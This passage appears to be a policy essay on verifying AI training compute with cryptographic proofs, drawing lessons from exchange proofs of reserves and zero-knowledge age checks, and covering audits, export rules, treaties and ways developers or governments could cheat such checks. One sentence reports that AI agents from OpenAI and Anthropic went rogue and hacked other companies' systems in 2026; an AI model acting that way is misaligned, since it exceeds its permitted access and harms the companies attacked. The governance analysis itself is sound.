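The flaws in exchanges' proofs could easily recur in proofs about compute. Several involved numbers too large for the space the software reserved. A total of 10²⁶ operations takes 87 binary digits to store, while ordinary software often allows 64. If a circuit's designer didn't allow for this, a developer might be able to push the count past its maximum so that it restarts from zero.

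Outsiders such as Hacken and Yivi found some of the worst problems in the earlier systems. A regulator that relied on proofs of compute would have good reason to insist that the checking software be public, even though the data behind each proof stayed secret.

A scheme for AI compute would also need a way to recheck old claims if a flaw were found, which neither Binance nor Zcash could offer. The developer could keep the underlying records under seal. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' prompts and answers would add only around 0.01% to the cost of processing them. Because the records would be sensitive, they suggest keeping them only briefly, perhaps for days, when a check finds nothing wrong. But Zcash's flaw went unnoticed for four years, and by then such records would be gone. No storage period avoids both the risk of exposing sensitive records and the risk of being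 unable to recheck old claims, so a regulator would have to decide which is worse.

### Panic, deadlines and platforms

Exchanges adopted proofs of reserves in a panic. EU countries are building age-check apps because the EU set a deadline, and zero-knowledge age checks reached many phones because Google added them to Google Wallet. Each of these causes has a partial counterpart in AI.

The public panicked about AI in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked other companies' systems. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (Rozen and Holland, 2026) connects the resulting scrutiny to a safety accord that President Trump and AI companies reached that September. But a proof of training compute would not have addressed the public's worry about what the agents did, whereas a proof of reserves at least addressed customers'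 fear, after FTX collapsed, that exchanges didn't have their money.

The Chip Security Act, in the version Rehman discusses, would give the US Commerce Department one year to require security measures on exported AI chips. In late 2026, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to include it in the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip-export bills for that package on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). However, the Act concerns smuggling, not training, and companies might comply through inspections or signed statements without any cryptographic proof. The EU's experience with identity wallets also suggests that a deadline can arrive before the privacy technology is ready.

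Nvidia's new requirement most resembles Google's decision, because in both cases one company can change the behaviour of many others without waiting for a law. So far, though, the requirement covers only the hardware's location and identity. Developers face no comparable pressure to prove how much compute they used for training.

Getting permission may prove a stronger incentive. Eva uses an age app because it lets her into a website, and a developer or chip buyer might accept checks for the same reason. Martin quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, who would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for chips. Baker and colleagues argue that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some blanket export bans and let chip makers sell more.

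The same bargain could apply to a pause in AI training. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims expertise, argues that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, but that better verification tools would let the data centres reopen. If that is right, the companies with the most to lose from a pause have a reason to pay for the tools before anyone negotiates one.

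### Would a regulator accept the proof?

Financial regulators have mostly given cryptographic proofs no formal role, while the EU's age app must use one wherever the phone supports it. The difference probably comes from who is allowed to see the records. A supervisor may inspect an exchange's books, so a proof can only supplement the inspection, but a proof can replace showing a user's passport to a website that has no legitimate reason to see it.

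By this reasoning, a national AI regulator would follow the financial pattern, because it can demand a developer's records and keep them confidential. A rival government would be in the position of a website checking ages. No American company would give China its model weights to prove that it had obeyed a treaty, nor would a Chinese company give its weights to the United States, so the two countries would need a way to verify compliance without revealing the weights.

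No AI regulator or leading laboratory appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a zero-knowledge proof of compliance with a compute limit. The measures they have agreed to are more like those used in finance. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits among the commitments in the September accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI laboratories agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of that month. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

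Mazars' work for Binance and the failed audits of FTX suggest that it matters who chooses the AI auditors' tests, whether the auditors can ask for evidence from outside the company, and whether their job includes checking training compute at all. A cryptographic commitment could help them even without a zero-knowledge proof. If each developer published a hash of its list of training runs every month, it could not rewrite the list without detection before the auditors arrived.

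Regulators would also need to decide what to do when a proof fails. A website that receives an invalid age proof turns the visitor away, but an invalid proof of compute might mean fraud or a software fault. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps: asking for an explanation, investigating the suspicious compute site, demanding more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, having the chips switched off while the investigation continues.

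### Where the analogy breaks down

In some ways AI compute is easier to check than exchange reserves or users' ages. A large exchange has millions of customers and an age-check app may have millions of users, but few companies can afford to train the largest AI models. A regulator could identify all of these companies and negotiate with each one.

AI hardware is also conspicuous. Baker and colleagues explain that AI chips are specialised and fill large buildings, whereas data and algorithms take up little physical space and electricity has many other uses. Inspectors can search a building for chips with more confidence than for an exchange's unrecorded debts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes inspections for chips in secret rooms at declared data centres.

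Lawmakers could limit how many chips a company may own. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would then only have to look for undeclared hardware and could ignore what the chips were doing. The rule would need much less cryptography than a limit on training, although it would restrict companies that wanted more chips for harmless work.

However, the comparison understates how powerful a cheat could be. An exchange that cheats usually has to deceive its own government, but under a treaty the cheat may be the government itself, which could keep inspectors out, threaten whistleblowers and tamper with chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools most useful for checking a treaty are also the least mature. It recommends using hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of waiting for tamper-proof hardware. Even so, it cites an estimate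 that secure features in chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Proofs of training also require far more computation than proofs of customers' balances, and the rules are less stable. Regulators may later want to replace a FLOP limit with restrictions on certain data or training methods, whereas "over 18" and "assets at least equal to liabilities" will mean the same thing in ten years. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes proofs of narrower properties, such as whether a developer added the promised random noise to protect the people in its training data. Each new rule of this kind would need its own circuit, and each new circuit could be missing a constraint.

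Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a fixed limit forever, because training methods keep improving. They see verification partly as a way to give society time to prepare for new AI abilities before they spread. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that limits would have to fall over time, which would make violations harder to find. They compare treaty proposals that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed the highest limit, while 100 chips in a shipping container could exceed the lowest in less than ten months.
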